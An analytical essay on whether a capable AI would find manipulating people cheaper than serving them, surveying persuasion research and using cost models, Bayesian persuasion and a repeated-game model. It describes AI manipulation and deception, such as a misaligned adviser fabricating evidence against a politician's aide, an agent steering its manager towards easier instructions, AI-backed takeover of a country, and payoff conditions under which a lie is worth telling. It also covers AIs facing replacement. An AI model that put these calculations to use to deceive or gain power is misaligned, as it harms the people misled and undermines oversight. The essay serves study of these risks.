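# Is It Cheaper for a Capable AI to Manipulate People Than to Serve Them?

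## What serving, persuading and manipulating people mean, and how to compare their costs

Anyone who needs votes, money, approval or obedience from other people has two broad options: give them something they value, or change what they believe. Companies, governments and political campaigns do both. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this choice a safety question. Some writers on AI risk hold that changing beliefs takes far less capability and fewer resources than providing real benefits, so an AI system short of both would manipulate people by default. Others think serving people is usually less demanding. The dispute is hard to follow without fixed terms, because a definition of manipulation can be loose enough to cover every advertisement or strict enough to exclude some of the forms that take the least effort.

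Suppose a mining company asks an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks largely on its own) to win the support of 10,000 residents for a new quarry. The agent could improve the residents' lives so that they support the quarry for what it brings them, or it could change their view of the quarry without improving their lives.

Serving people means getting what one wants from them by giving them something they value and would still value if fully informed. A free tonic that residents like only because they wrongly believe it cures arthritis would not count. Material service consists of physical goods, money or physical work, such as a clinic, resurfaced roads or a yearly payment to each household. Informational service consists of accurate answers, advice, software or other digital work, such as helping residents with their tax forms or tutoring their children. An AI system with no money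 or machinery can still provide informational service, so a comparison of persuasion with material service alone is biased against serving.

Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or choices by communication, whether honest or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses the word in much the same way. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion more broadly, as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not the change is intended. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of this.

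Serving and persuading overlap. If a resident asks how much dust the quarry would raise and gets a correct answer, they have received a service and may also change their mind. Honest persuasion can therefore be partly a service. The opposite of serving is manipulation, the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement, often covertly.

Deception is one part of manipulation. A deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This doesn't require lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight and recites real, recent plane crashes. The quarry agent could do the same by listing every real accident at a rival site and letting residents infer that its own site is safer.

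### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument and leaves people free to weigh it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adopts this contrast but acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to apply it, a disagreement older than AI. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and that none of these covers every case people ordinarily call manipulative.

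Two of the rival definitions give different answers in the quarry case. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place it between rational persuasion and coercion, as pressure that is hard to resist but not overwhelming. Suppose the agent writes every week to each resident who has not signed, with a true list of the neighbours who have. It says openly that it wants a signature, and it reminds the resident what those neighbours will think of anyone who holds out. The letters hide nothing, so they are not manipulation under the first definition, but they plainly are under the second.

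On trickery accounts, letters that make residents feel more guilt than the situation warrants trick them into an unfitting emotion. If the letters only wear residents down, it is unclear whether they trick anyone. Carroll and colleagues would call the letters persuasion if residents know about the influence and accept it, and coercion if they know about it and do not accept it. Calling the letters coercion seems a stretch, since residents can still throw them away.

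When comparing costs, it is better to define manipulation too broadly than too narrowly. A definition that requires hidden influence would exclude open pressure of this kind, which takes very little effort to apply. If residents sign because the letters have exhausted them, and would not have signed on their own assessment of the quarry, the agent has bypassed their judgement whether or not it hid anything. Akbulut and colleagues in effect use a broad definition too, since their eight manipulative cues include appeals to guilt and pressure to conform, neither of which has to be concealed.

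Manipulation does not have to be harmful either. The quarry might be good for the district, but frightening people into supporting it would still bypass their judgement. Whether manipulation requires intent is a harder question. Carroll and colleagues list intent as one of four features a definition might use, along with incentives, covertness and harm, but they find no agreed way to measure it in an AI system. A definition without intent would count accidents as manipulation. An incentive is easier to identify, though a system can have one without acting on it.

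### Three kinds of cost

The agent has to pay an entry cost before it wins any supporters. A clinic needs a building, a doctor, a licence and a supply of medicines before it can treat anyone, and if one of these is missing, the money spent on the others wins no support. A persuasion campaign needs a capable language model and a way to reach the residents. Tax advice needs almost the same things, which is one reason to treat informational service separately from material service.

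The next cost is that of each additional person. For an AI, this includes more than the little computing power needed for another message, because a message has no effect on someone who never sees it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and notes that most research on AI measures only acceptance. Researchers pay people to read messages in a laboratory, but outside it the persuader has to buy exposure, and Bengio and colleagues report that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it.

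Some costs come later, as penalties, lost trust or continuing obligations. The clinic needs staff every year, and closing it might lose the support it won. Even open persuasion has later costs. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of campaign outreach, varying whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade and whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking. In both countries, respondents judged the persuasive version more damaging to trust in the organisation behind it, and they also rated the chatbot version less favourably than the human one. Because respondents were reacting to a description that stated the purpose openly, the results are weak evidence about a campaign that conceals what it is doing.

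Hiding manipulation delays the loss of trust until someone finds out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI agent that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective, then told them about it. Afterwards they trusted AI assistants in general less, not just the agent that had misled them. Manipulation therefore also harms other developers and their users, so a manipulator that counts only its own losses will underestimate the total harm.

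### Cost per changed outcome

To compare the routes one needs a common unit, and the natural one is the cost per changed outcome: everything spent on a group, divided by the number of people whose vote, purchase or view changed because of it. The same quantity can be written per person:

**cost per changed outcome = spending per person reached ÷ share of those reached who change**

Chen and colleagues use such a measure, dollars per persuaded voter, to compare chatbots with campaign advertising. Real prices vary a good deal, so the calculation is clearer with invented ones. Suppose the quarry agent pays $2 to get a message to a resident, and one resident in a hundred changes sides as a result. Each new supporter costs $2 ÷ 0.01 = $200. Now suppose a clinic visit costs $60 and wins over 40 in every hundred visitors. Each new supporter costs $60 ÷ 0.40 = $150, even though a visit costs thirty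 times as much as a message.

Small changes reverse the result. If two residents in a hundred respond to the message, its cost per supporter halves to $100, making persuasion cheaper. If opening the clinic takes $1 million before the first visit, that adds $100 for each of the 10,000 supporters and raises the clinic's cost to $250 per supporter, above the message's original $200. Spread over 100,000 supporters, the $1 million would add only $10 each. Population size also limits persuasion. If one resident in a hundred responds, the agent must reach a million people to gain 10,000 supporters, and in a district of 200,000 it could win only 2,000.

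The share of people who change is difficult to estimate, and three research terms help in interpreting it. A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages, so a rise in support from 40% to 44% is four points (and a tenth of its former level). A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. Researchers divide effects by it to compare studies that use different scales. A control group is a comparable set of people who do not get the treatment, so their answers show what would have happened without it.

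What each study measures depends on what its control group received. Chen and colleagues showed theirs a video on an unrelated subject, so their comparison measures the whole effect of the message. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards that argued for one side, so their comparison measures how much better the AI did than one-sided text, not its total effect.

Average shifts in belief can also mislead. If every resident moves three points towards supporting the quarry on a 100-point scale, every vote may well stay the same. Chen and colleagues address this by also sorting answers into support and non-support, which gives a share that fits the formula.

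Another common statistic, the *persuasion rate*, is easily confused with that share. As the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow defined it in 2010, it is the difference in behaviour between treated and untreated groups, divided by the difference in exposure and then by the share of people who would not have acted without the message. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, applies the method to political donations and assumes that 16% of people would have donated regardless, which leaves 84% open to persuasion. The last division makes the rate larger than the share of all people reached who change. If half the district already favours the quarry, a persuasion rate of 2% means that only 1% of the people reached have changed sides, so putting 2% into the cost formula gives half the true cost.

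### Measured persuasion is mostly not manipulation

Most experiments on AI and belief measure persuasion in the broad sense, and much of that persuasion seems to work by informing people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who each believed some conspiracy theory. Most discussed their theory with an AI that argued against it, while a control group of 203 talked to an AI about something unrelated. The researchers removed possible causes of the AI's effect on belief one at a time. The effect held up when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, or even told the model to inform and not to persuade. It weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade without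 facts or arguments.

If that result carries over to other subjects, the effort needed to persuade people depends heavily on whether the facts support the persuader's case. The researchers were arguing against beliefs that are mostly false, with a great deal of evidence to draw on. A quarry agent is in a similar position if its dust measurements support its case, but otherwise it cannot assume that persuasion will take the same effort. Bengio and colleagues list as an open question whether AI systems are equally able to produce true and false beliefs.

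Adding manipulation to persuasion does not reliably improve it either. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave the model a covert goal in every conversation, but told it to use manipulative cues in only some of them. In discussions of public policy, such cues appeared in 30.3% of its replies with that instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they moved. The instruction did help on some measures in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and disparaging other groups with more, but these correlations may partly reflect which participants received which cues. The study's outcome measure, "persuasive efficacy", counts everyone who moved, whether a manipulative cue or an ordinary argument moved them.

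Smith and colleagues come closer to measuring manipulation itself, because their agent used manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim. Participants who received no warning moved 15.3 points towards that aim on a 100-point scale, while those who saw the tactics labelled on screen during the conversation moved 3.3 points. The 12-point difference is considerable, at about half a standard deviation. No group heard an honest case for the same conclusion, so the experiment can't show how much of the 15.3-point shift honest argument would have produced. The evidence for the effect of the labels is stronger. If the share of people who change their minds falls in the same proportion as the average shift, manipulation costs more than four times as much for each mind changed when its targets can see the tactics.

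## The case that manipulation is cheaper

Some writers who think manipulating people takes less effort than serving them reason from the business of technology firms, others from the logic of pursuing a goal, and others from the way AI systems learn. A Harvard researcher has added a theorem about why persuasion takes people so much effort. All of them say more about how easy influence could become than about how much effort it takes to serve people, so their comparison is incomplete.

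### What technology firms already do

*AI as a Civilizational Risk*, a six-part series that PashaKamyshev posted on the forum LessWrong in 2022, is perhaps the bluntest version of this argument. The author, who has worked for social media companies and search engines, thinks most people wrongly picture AI as a machine for making goods or replacing workers, when the largest technology firms make their money from "behavioral modification", which means getting people to click, buy and come back. The author expects AI to have its largest effects there, and argues that pushing people towards digital addiction, advertised products or political extremes is "more straightforward than setting up robust and safe molecular factories".

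Molecular factories, which would assemble goods from individual molecules, are about the hardest material service anyone has proposed. Nearly everything else is easier, including running a clinic. The series also describes a much easier service, the search engine. Social media companies tune their feeds to maximise the time people spend on the site, whereas a search company counts it as a success when someone clicks a result quickly and does not return in the same session. Both make their money largely from advertising, so a firm can apparently profit from attention while giving people what they came for.

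The series' better argument is about measurement. A firm can easily measure how long someone spends on its site, but to improve that person's life it needs some account of which changes to a person are improvements, and people disagree about that. The author raises this problem for "defensive" AI, software that would browse alongside someone and flag hostile content. Training it with existing methods would require examples labelled by which mental states are better than others. This is the basis for the series' slogan that altering people for the worse with AI is easier than altering them for the better. The asymmetry is plausible, but it weakens wherever people can judge the benefit for themselves, as when a household receives $500.

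Spam is the main example of what the author calls an *anti-economy*, in which a few people take the benefits and everyone else bears the costs. In an invented example, a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages and ten recipients buy something, so each sale costs the spammer $10. If every recipient loses five seconds deleting the message, and their time is worth $20 an hour, they lose nearly $28,000 in total, or about $2,800 per sale. The cost per changed outcome leaves out these losses, so manipulation can be the cheapest option for the agent even when it costs everyone else far more. Spammers do bear some of the damage, because once people assume that every call from an unknown number is spam, they stop answering, and the next spammer pays more for each sale.

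*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models a related asymmetry. It assumes that AI can replace labour in making low-quality content but only assists human experts in making high-quality content. As AI gets cheaper, the cost of low-quality content can therefore fall towards zero, while high-quality content still requires at least the expert's time. This would favour manipulation if manipulation were mostly low-quality content and service mostly expert work, but careful fraud takes skill, and some useful services, such as correctly answering a question about bin collection, don't need an expert. The asymmetry also disappears if AI can do the expert's part.

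The LessWrong series also includes forecasts, such as a 31% chance that Western civilisation collapses by 2033 and about 92% by 2070 unless people change how they develop AI. These are the author's own guesses, and the argument about manipulation does not depend on them.

### A goal that runs through its users

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gets to a similar place without any advertising industry. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The argument is short:

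1. An agent chooses the plan that it expects to do best by its goal.
2. Reaching the goal involves the agent's users or programmers, who give it instructions and can interfere with it.
3. What these people do depends partly on how the agent treats them.
4. Some of the available plans therefore work by changing the people, and if one of these does best, the agent will choose it unless its designers have ruled it out.

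A companion entry, *User maximization* (2016), shows how a designer could build this in by accident. Suppose the designer tells an AI to maximise the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If the instruction *u* is fixed, the AI looks for the policy *p* that makes *u* most likely to succeed. If the instruction can vary with the policy, the AI is maximising something else:

**sum over all instructions *u* of: P(user gives *u*, under *p*) × P(AI carries out *u*, under *p*)**

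The agent can now raise its score by getting easier instructions. Say the mining company wants it to win over a hostile village council, which it has a 30% chance of doing. Months of honest work would raise this to 50%. But a few discouraging remarks would make the manager 80% likely to settle for delivering leaflets, which the agent can do 99% of the time. The remarks bring its chance of carrying out whichever instruction it gets to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 85%.

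The logic is sound, but it shows less than it might seem to about whether manipulation is easier than service. The agent does better with the remarks here because the invented numbers make them effective and give them no downside. If the manager were likely to see through them and replace the agent, it would do better with the honest work. The remarks don't have to be manipulative either, since a truthful warning that the council will never budge would also produce an easier instruction. Yudkowsky's argument does show that an agent can gain from changing its users even when nobody designed it to influence anyone.

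### Persuasion is easy to practise

The argument most directly about cost concerns training. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), an essay based heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, describes persuasion as profitable and easy to train for. An AI system improves by making an attempt, getting a score and adjusting. An attempt at persuasion can take minutes, and someone can score it immediately by asking the listener what they now think. Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations, at about $3.33 each, if a developer paid people $20 an hour to talk to the system and then report their opinions. By contrast, if a system were learning to run a clinic, it might take a year to see whether one plan had worked.

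The $100 million is an entry cost. Spread over only the 10,000 residents near the quarry, it would come to $10,000 each. A resource-limited agent could not pay it and would have to rely on someone else having paid. Barnes thinks someone may well pay it, because companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020 and entertainment firms have their own reasons to build charismatic characters.

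Barnes's argument is probably the best one for this view, because it also applies to informational service. To train a system to convince people, a developer only has to ask listeners whether they were convinced. To train it to be right about a disputed question, the developer needs someone who knows the answer. A company that trains on customer approval alone will therefore tend to get a system that tells people what they want to hear, even if nobody at the company intended that. But much informational service doesn't have this problem. A developer can check a program by running tests, which costs far less than $3.33. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how an AI might gain power, expects superhuman ability in programming and mathematics long before superhuman persuasion, and suspects that feedback on persuasion is rather slow.

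Barnes has doubts of her own. What people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, let alone what they will act on. Human ancestors gained both by manipulating others and by resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks. She defines highly competent persuasion as an AI that about half the people who talk to it come to trust above other sources, despite a warning that it may be lying. She gives a 15% chance that this becomes possible at least a year before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods. She gives 30% each to a companion with the influence of an opinionated partner and to an assistant whose advice people trust over their friends', and says all these numbers are "very made-up". The two kinds she thinks more likely work through months of company or useful help, which takes far more effort than sending a message.

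Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argues that even modest persuasion would matter. He points out that most persuasion tools already exist in weak form and can improve without general intelligence, and that an idea spreading 10% better than before is already a big deal. Such an advantage would compound if it lasted. If an idea's audience grew 10% relative to its rival's in every round of spreading, it would grow nearly sevenfold relative to the rival's after twenty rounds. However, he labels the essay speculation and expects defences to improve too.

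### Earned trust and borrowed hands

A more recent argument depends very little on rhetorical skill. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing (2026) imagines a busy politician advised by an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI reports, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is working against the politician. A think tank report and many letters from constituents seem to support the claim, but the AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. The politician has no more reason to check this claim than the AI's many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true. Other people might try to correct the claim, but Rushing expects the AI to filter much of what the politician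 reads.

A commenter objected that this is a problem of deference to competence and has little to do with persuasion. Rushing partly agreed, replying that the AI may not need to be that good at persuasion, because its influence comes from trust and control over information. A lie that someone believes out of deference is still manipulation. But the objection does affect how much effort manipulation takes, because the AI has to serve the politician well for months before it can deceive them once. Rushing also has in mind AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. His scenario supports the claim that a very capable AI, once trusted, could tell its next lie with almost no extra effort, but it counts against the claim that an AI would manipulate people because it wasn't capable enough to serve them.

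In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a capable AI that has no physical means of acting. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which it could use to escape human control, win support and get people to act as it wants, including doing physical tasks it cannot do itself. But Bostrom does not present manipulation as the easy option. Economic productivity is on the same list, and each ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together.

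The anonymous-looking title aside, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets a lower bar.

One author suggests that an AI could back several ambitious people at once, drop those who fail and help the most successful take over a country. Twentieth-century dictators had enough power to order whatever infrastructure they needed. In the comments, one reader asked what such an AI would do with power if it could not run an economy without people. Another answered that it would convince everyone AI was safe and press for robots. Under either plan, somebody still has to produce complex goods, with all the skills and suppliers they require. Persuasion changes who supplies these things without removing the need for them. Helping an ambitious politician win office also serves that politician, at least at first.

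### Why the right message is hard to find

Lawyers, advertisers and campaign strategists are expensive, which would be odd if persuasion were easy. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers an explanation from computer science. It covers informational persuasion, in which a sender chooses which facts to disclose or how to frame facts that are already public.

Suppose the quarry agent knows a number of true facts. A resident starts with a probability for each way the world might be, and each fact rules some of these out. The agent reports a selection of facts, *R*, and the resident recalculates the probability of *E*, that the quarry would be good for the district:

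**P(*E* given *R*) = P(*E* and every fact in *R*) ÷ P(every fact in *R*)**

The problem is to decide whether any selection of facts would raise this to some threshold *p*. The agent can check a given selection quickly, but finding one that reaches the threshold can be slow, because each fact can change what the others mean. For example, a list of dust complaints looks bad for the quarry until the resident learns that they all predate its new filters. The agent therefore can't always rate the facts one at a time, and may have to try combinations. Ten facts allow 1,024 selections, and fifty allow more than a thousand trillion.

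NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Wojtowicz proves that informational persuasion is both in NP and NP-hard. He thinks this helps explain why people accept arguments they could have worked out from public information, and why persuasion takes so much skilled labour.

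Wojtowicz's proof has a gap. To show that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a known hard problem into it. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, the problem of choosing sets from a given collection so that together they contain every item exactly once. His translation sets *p* at certainty and makes *E* compatible with every fact. Reporting an extra fact then never hurts, so the sender can report them all and see whether that works. For example, if the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, reporting all three corresponding facts makes the resident certain, but no choice of these sets covers each item exactly once.

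The theorem is still true, and a reduction from a different problem, set cover, proves it. In set cover, one must choose at most *k* sets that together contain every item. Let each item be a likely way for the quarry to be bad, and let each fact rule out all the items in one set, along with one less likely way for the quarry to be good. Add one way for the quarry to be bad that no fact rules out. With suitable probabilities and a threshold below certainty, the agent succeeds only if it rules out every item using at most *k* facts, which means solving set cover.

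The repair also shows that the difficulty is in deciding what to leave out. A sender who reports everything has no search to do, although the resident may not have time to read it all. So in this model the computation goes into selective disclosure, which is a common method of manipulation.

That difficulty is a worst case, however. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, for example when the facts are random measurements and the claim concerns their average. To make the quarry look clean, the agent only has to sort its dust readings and report the lowest. The resident in the model also never asks what the agent left out, though a wary person would. The theorem does not cover fear, pressure or outright lies.

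The result implies that persuasion took a lot of effort when people had to do the searching, and AI reduces the effort of each step without making the problem any less hard. But AI does the same for other work that is hard to do and easy to check. Wojtowicz himself compares persuasion to mathematical proof, and drawing up a bus timetable or repairing a program is much the same. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the effort needed for persuasion will fall faster than the effort needed for informational service.

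### What would have to be true

None of these writers measures both the cost of manipulating people and the cost of serving them. For manipulation to be cheaper, and for AI systems to choose it for that reason, the following premises would have to hold. The last two concern incentives and behaviour, and the rest concern cost.

1. Goods that people value require many production capabilities, and an AI would lack enough of them to make material service expensive.
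2. Informational service, which needs few of those capabilities, costs more than manipulation for the same result. The comparison with molecular factories passes over this premise entirely.
3. What an AI tells people changes their beliefs by enough, and for long enough, to change what they do.
4. The AI can reach people cheaply, even after counting the cost of training and any service it must provide to earn their trust.
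5. Deception or pressure achieves the result at a lower cost than honest argument would.
6. Exposure as a manipulator, growing wariness and lost trust do not use up the saving, or else other people bear those costs.
7. The agent's goal or training rewards it for how people respond, whether or not they benefit.
8. AI systems with such an incentive act on it.

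## The case that serving people is cheaper

Anyone who doubts that manipulating people takes less effort than serving them can challenge these premises with three independent arguments. People may be harder to mislead than the premises imply. Deception may lose the AI more in later dealings than it saves today. And an AI may be able to help people with so little effort that manipulation would save almost nothing. Each argument has a serious weakness.

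### People resist

*Not Born Yesterday* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, makes the fullest case that people are hard to mislead. It starts from the evolutionary puzzle of why anyone listens to anyone else. Mercier's answer, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that both speaker and listener must gain from communication on average. If listening had done people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop, much as cave animals lose their sight. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, and the dogs can rely on this as a sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle cannot do it. A foetus cannot reliably signal to its mother how much food it needs, so both produce large amounts of hormones as they compete over resources, and the foetus ends up with no more than it would have got anyway.

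Humans take in far more information from one another than other apes do, and Mercier argues that they can do so because they check it. He calls these checks *open vigilance*, a new name for the idea that he, Sperber, Clément and colleagues put forward in *Epistemic Vigilance*. People compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether its source is competent and means them well. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), Mercier concludes from experimental psychology that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments.

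This account predicts that tired or distracted people become more stubborn, not more gullible. Mercier defends the prediction in *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, an essay for the magazine Reason. Chinese forces held roughly 4,400 American soldiers during the Korean War. Afterwards 23 of them, about half a percent, chose to go to China, and newspapers took this as proof of brainwashing. Mercier thinks even these 23 were not converts, since they had collaborated in the camps and expected a court martial at home. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to have better evidence of gullibility. His participants read statements such as "a ghoren is a jug", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and learned a second later whether each was true. Those whom the experimenters interrupted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true, and Gilbert concluded that people believe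 first and doubt afterwards. Mercier replies that nobody has grounds for doubting that a ghoren is a jug. When a statement concerns something people know about, such as "soft soap is edible", their first reaction is to reject it.

If strangers' messages rarely get past these checks, few of the people they reach will change, and each changed outcome will take a lot of resources. Mercier writes that what does get past them is "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". An agent acquires the trust and the reputation for expertise mostly by being useful for a long time, as the politician's AI adviser did, so the effort of that long service should be counted as part of what it takes to start manipulating people.

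One objection is that people evolved to judge neighbours, not advertisers or chatbots. Mercier accepts the mismatch but thinks it is modest. He compares it to diet, where even overweight people surrounded by cheap food exceed their calorie needs by only about 10%. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because people become overweight through small errors that always run in the same direction, and someone who profits from such an error has good reason to keep it going.

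People can also be discriminating and still be wrong. A *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the website Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are not gullible, but doubts that their vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The checks Mercier describes test whether a claim is plausible, well argued and from a trustworthy source, and a false claim can pass all three. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this when they had people discuss British policy questions with human or AI persuaders and fact-checked the persuaders' claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to the listener's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

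That is a real problem for the argument from vigilance, but it doesn't refute the argument. The listeners were in a paid study, had nothing to lose by being wrong about national policy, and may not have tried very hard to check.

### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think chance limits how well anyone can do this, and that skilled humans are already close to that limit. They also complain that the usual tests are too easy because people have little to lose. Some tests ask people only what they believe after a conversation, and others ask them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure.

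Later results contradict part of this argument. AI has since beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers at persuasion in typed conversation, so trained humans are not close to the limit there. The prediction about self-interest has held up better, but mainly because it hasn't been fairly tested. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people to give more real money than the fundraisers could, but the money came out of a £1 bonus and went to Save the Children. That is an even smaller sacrifice than the one Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed, and it hardly harms the donor's interests.

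### How far a rational audience can be moved

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a persuader could achieve against an audience that makes no mistakes. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge starts out thinking that a defendant has a 0.3 chance of being guilty and will convict if that rises to at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report whatever turns up.

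A judge who reasons correctly may become more or less confident in any single case, but the changes have to cancel out, so that the judge's average belief across all cases stays at 0.3. Every conviction uses up at least 0.5 of that average. If the prosecutor wins a share *q* of the cases, then 0.5 × *q* cannot exceed 0.3, and *q* cannot exceed 0.6. In general:

**largest share won = starting belief ÷ belief needed to act**

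Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can get 60 convicted by designing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The formula makes Narayanan and Kapoor's point about self-interest more precise. Suppose a resident who acts on a claim gains *B* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if the resident's belief in the claim is at least *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*). Someone risking nine dollars to gain one has to be 90% sure, so with the same starting belief of 0.3, the persuader can win at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or a third, of the time. The persuader does better when the resident has less to lose relative to the possible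 gain.

But the bound is weaker support for the view that manipulation is expensive than it first appears. A fully informative investigation would have convicted only the 30 guilty defendants out of 100. By choosing carefully what to find out, the prosecutor convicts 60, even though the judge is not gullible.

The bound also assumes that the judge shares the prosecutor's starting belief, updates it by the rules of probability, and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender facing such an audience gains nothing from being free to hide or distort results, because the audience allows for that too. If the quarry agent publishes only its lowest dust readings and residents take them for the complete set, their average belief can rise well above where it started, and the bound no longer applies. Listeners who cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate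 ones seem likely to make this kind of mistake.

### Honest dealing pays over time

An agent that meets the same people again has a reason to serve them even if it could fool them today. Suppose serving earns the agent *m* each period, after costs. Manipulating earns *g* each period until someone catches the agent, after which it earns nothing. The chance of detection in each period is *d*. The discount factor, *k*, is the value the agent puts today on a dollar it will receive next period. If *k* is 0.95, that dollar is worth 95 cents now, either because the agent is impatient or because it may not be around to collect.

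Serving brings in *m*, then *k* × *m*, then *k*² × *m* and so on, which adds up to *m* ÷ (1 − *k*). Manipulation shrinks faster, because each further period counts only if the agent has escaped detection so far. Serving therefore wins if:

**m ÷ (1 − k) > g ÷ (1 − k(1 − d))**

Rearranging this condition shows that manipulation must yield more than 1 + *kd* ÷ (1 − *k*) times as much per period as serving to be the better choice. If both routes win the agent the same amount and manipulation costs nothing, serving is still better as long as its costs use up no more than a certain share of what the agent wins, and this multiple determines that share.

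| Discount factor *k* | Detection chance *d* | Manipulation must pay | Serving wins if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.9 times as much | 66% of what it wins |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.2 times as much | 16% of what it wins |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.1 times as much | 9% of what it wins |

In the top row, deception carries a one-in-ten risk of detection each period, and a patient agent can spend nearly two-thirds of its income on a clinic and still do better than if it had deceived people for free. This advantage disappears when detection is weak, because the manipulator then keeps its income for almost as long as an honest agent would. It also disappears when the agent has a short horizon. With *k* at 0.5, the agent cares little about anything beyond the next two or three periods, so losing its reputation matters little to it, however likely that loss is.

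*d* depends a good deal on scale. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents has a one-in-10,000 chance per month of noticing the deception and telling everyone. There is then about a 63% chance each month that at least one of them will, and at *k* = 0.95 manipulation would have to yield 13 times as much as serving. An adviser who deceives one person in private doesn't run this risk. Mass manipulation may therefore be a worse bet than private manipulation, even though people tend to fear mass manipulation by AI more.

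The model assumes that an agent picks one policy and keeps to it. A cleverer agent would serve people until a lie became worth telling. The same multiple applies here: a single lie in an otherwise honest relationship is worth telling if it brings in more than 1 + *kd* ÷ (1 − *k*) times an ordinary period's earnings. For an agent with *k* at 0.95, even a lie that someone is certain to discover is worth telling if it earns more than 20 times as much. Repeated dealing therefore protects people far better against small frauds than against large ones. The trusted political adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, for example, might gain more from controlling one decision than from months of good advice.

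It also matters that the manipulator personally loses the future income. An agent that can start again under another name loses much less.

### Trade between AIs and people

An AI system that expects its owner to replace it next month has a very low *k*. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law puts artificial general intelligence whose goals differ from its makers' in about this situation. Such a system is a company's property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI owns nothing and already expects someone to shut it down or reprogram it, so threats of punishment give it little further reason to behave.

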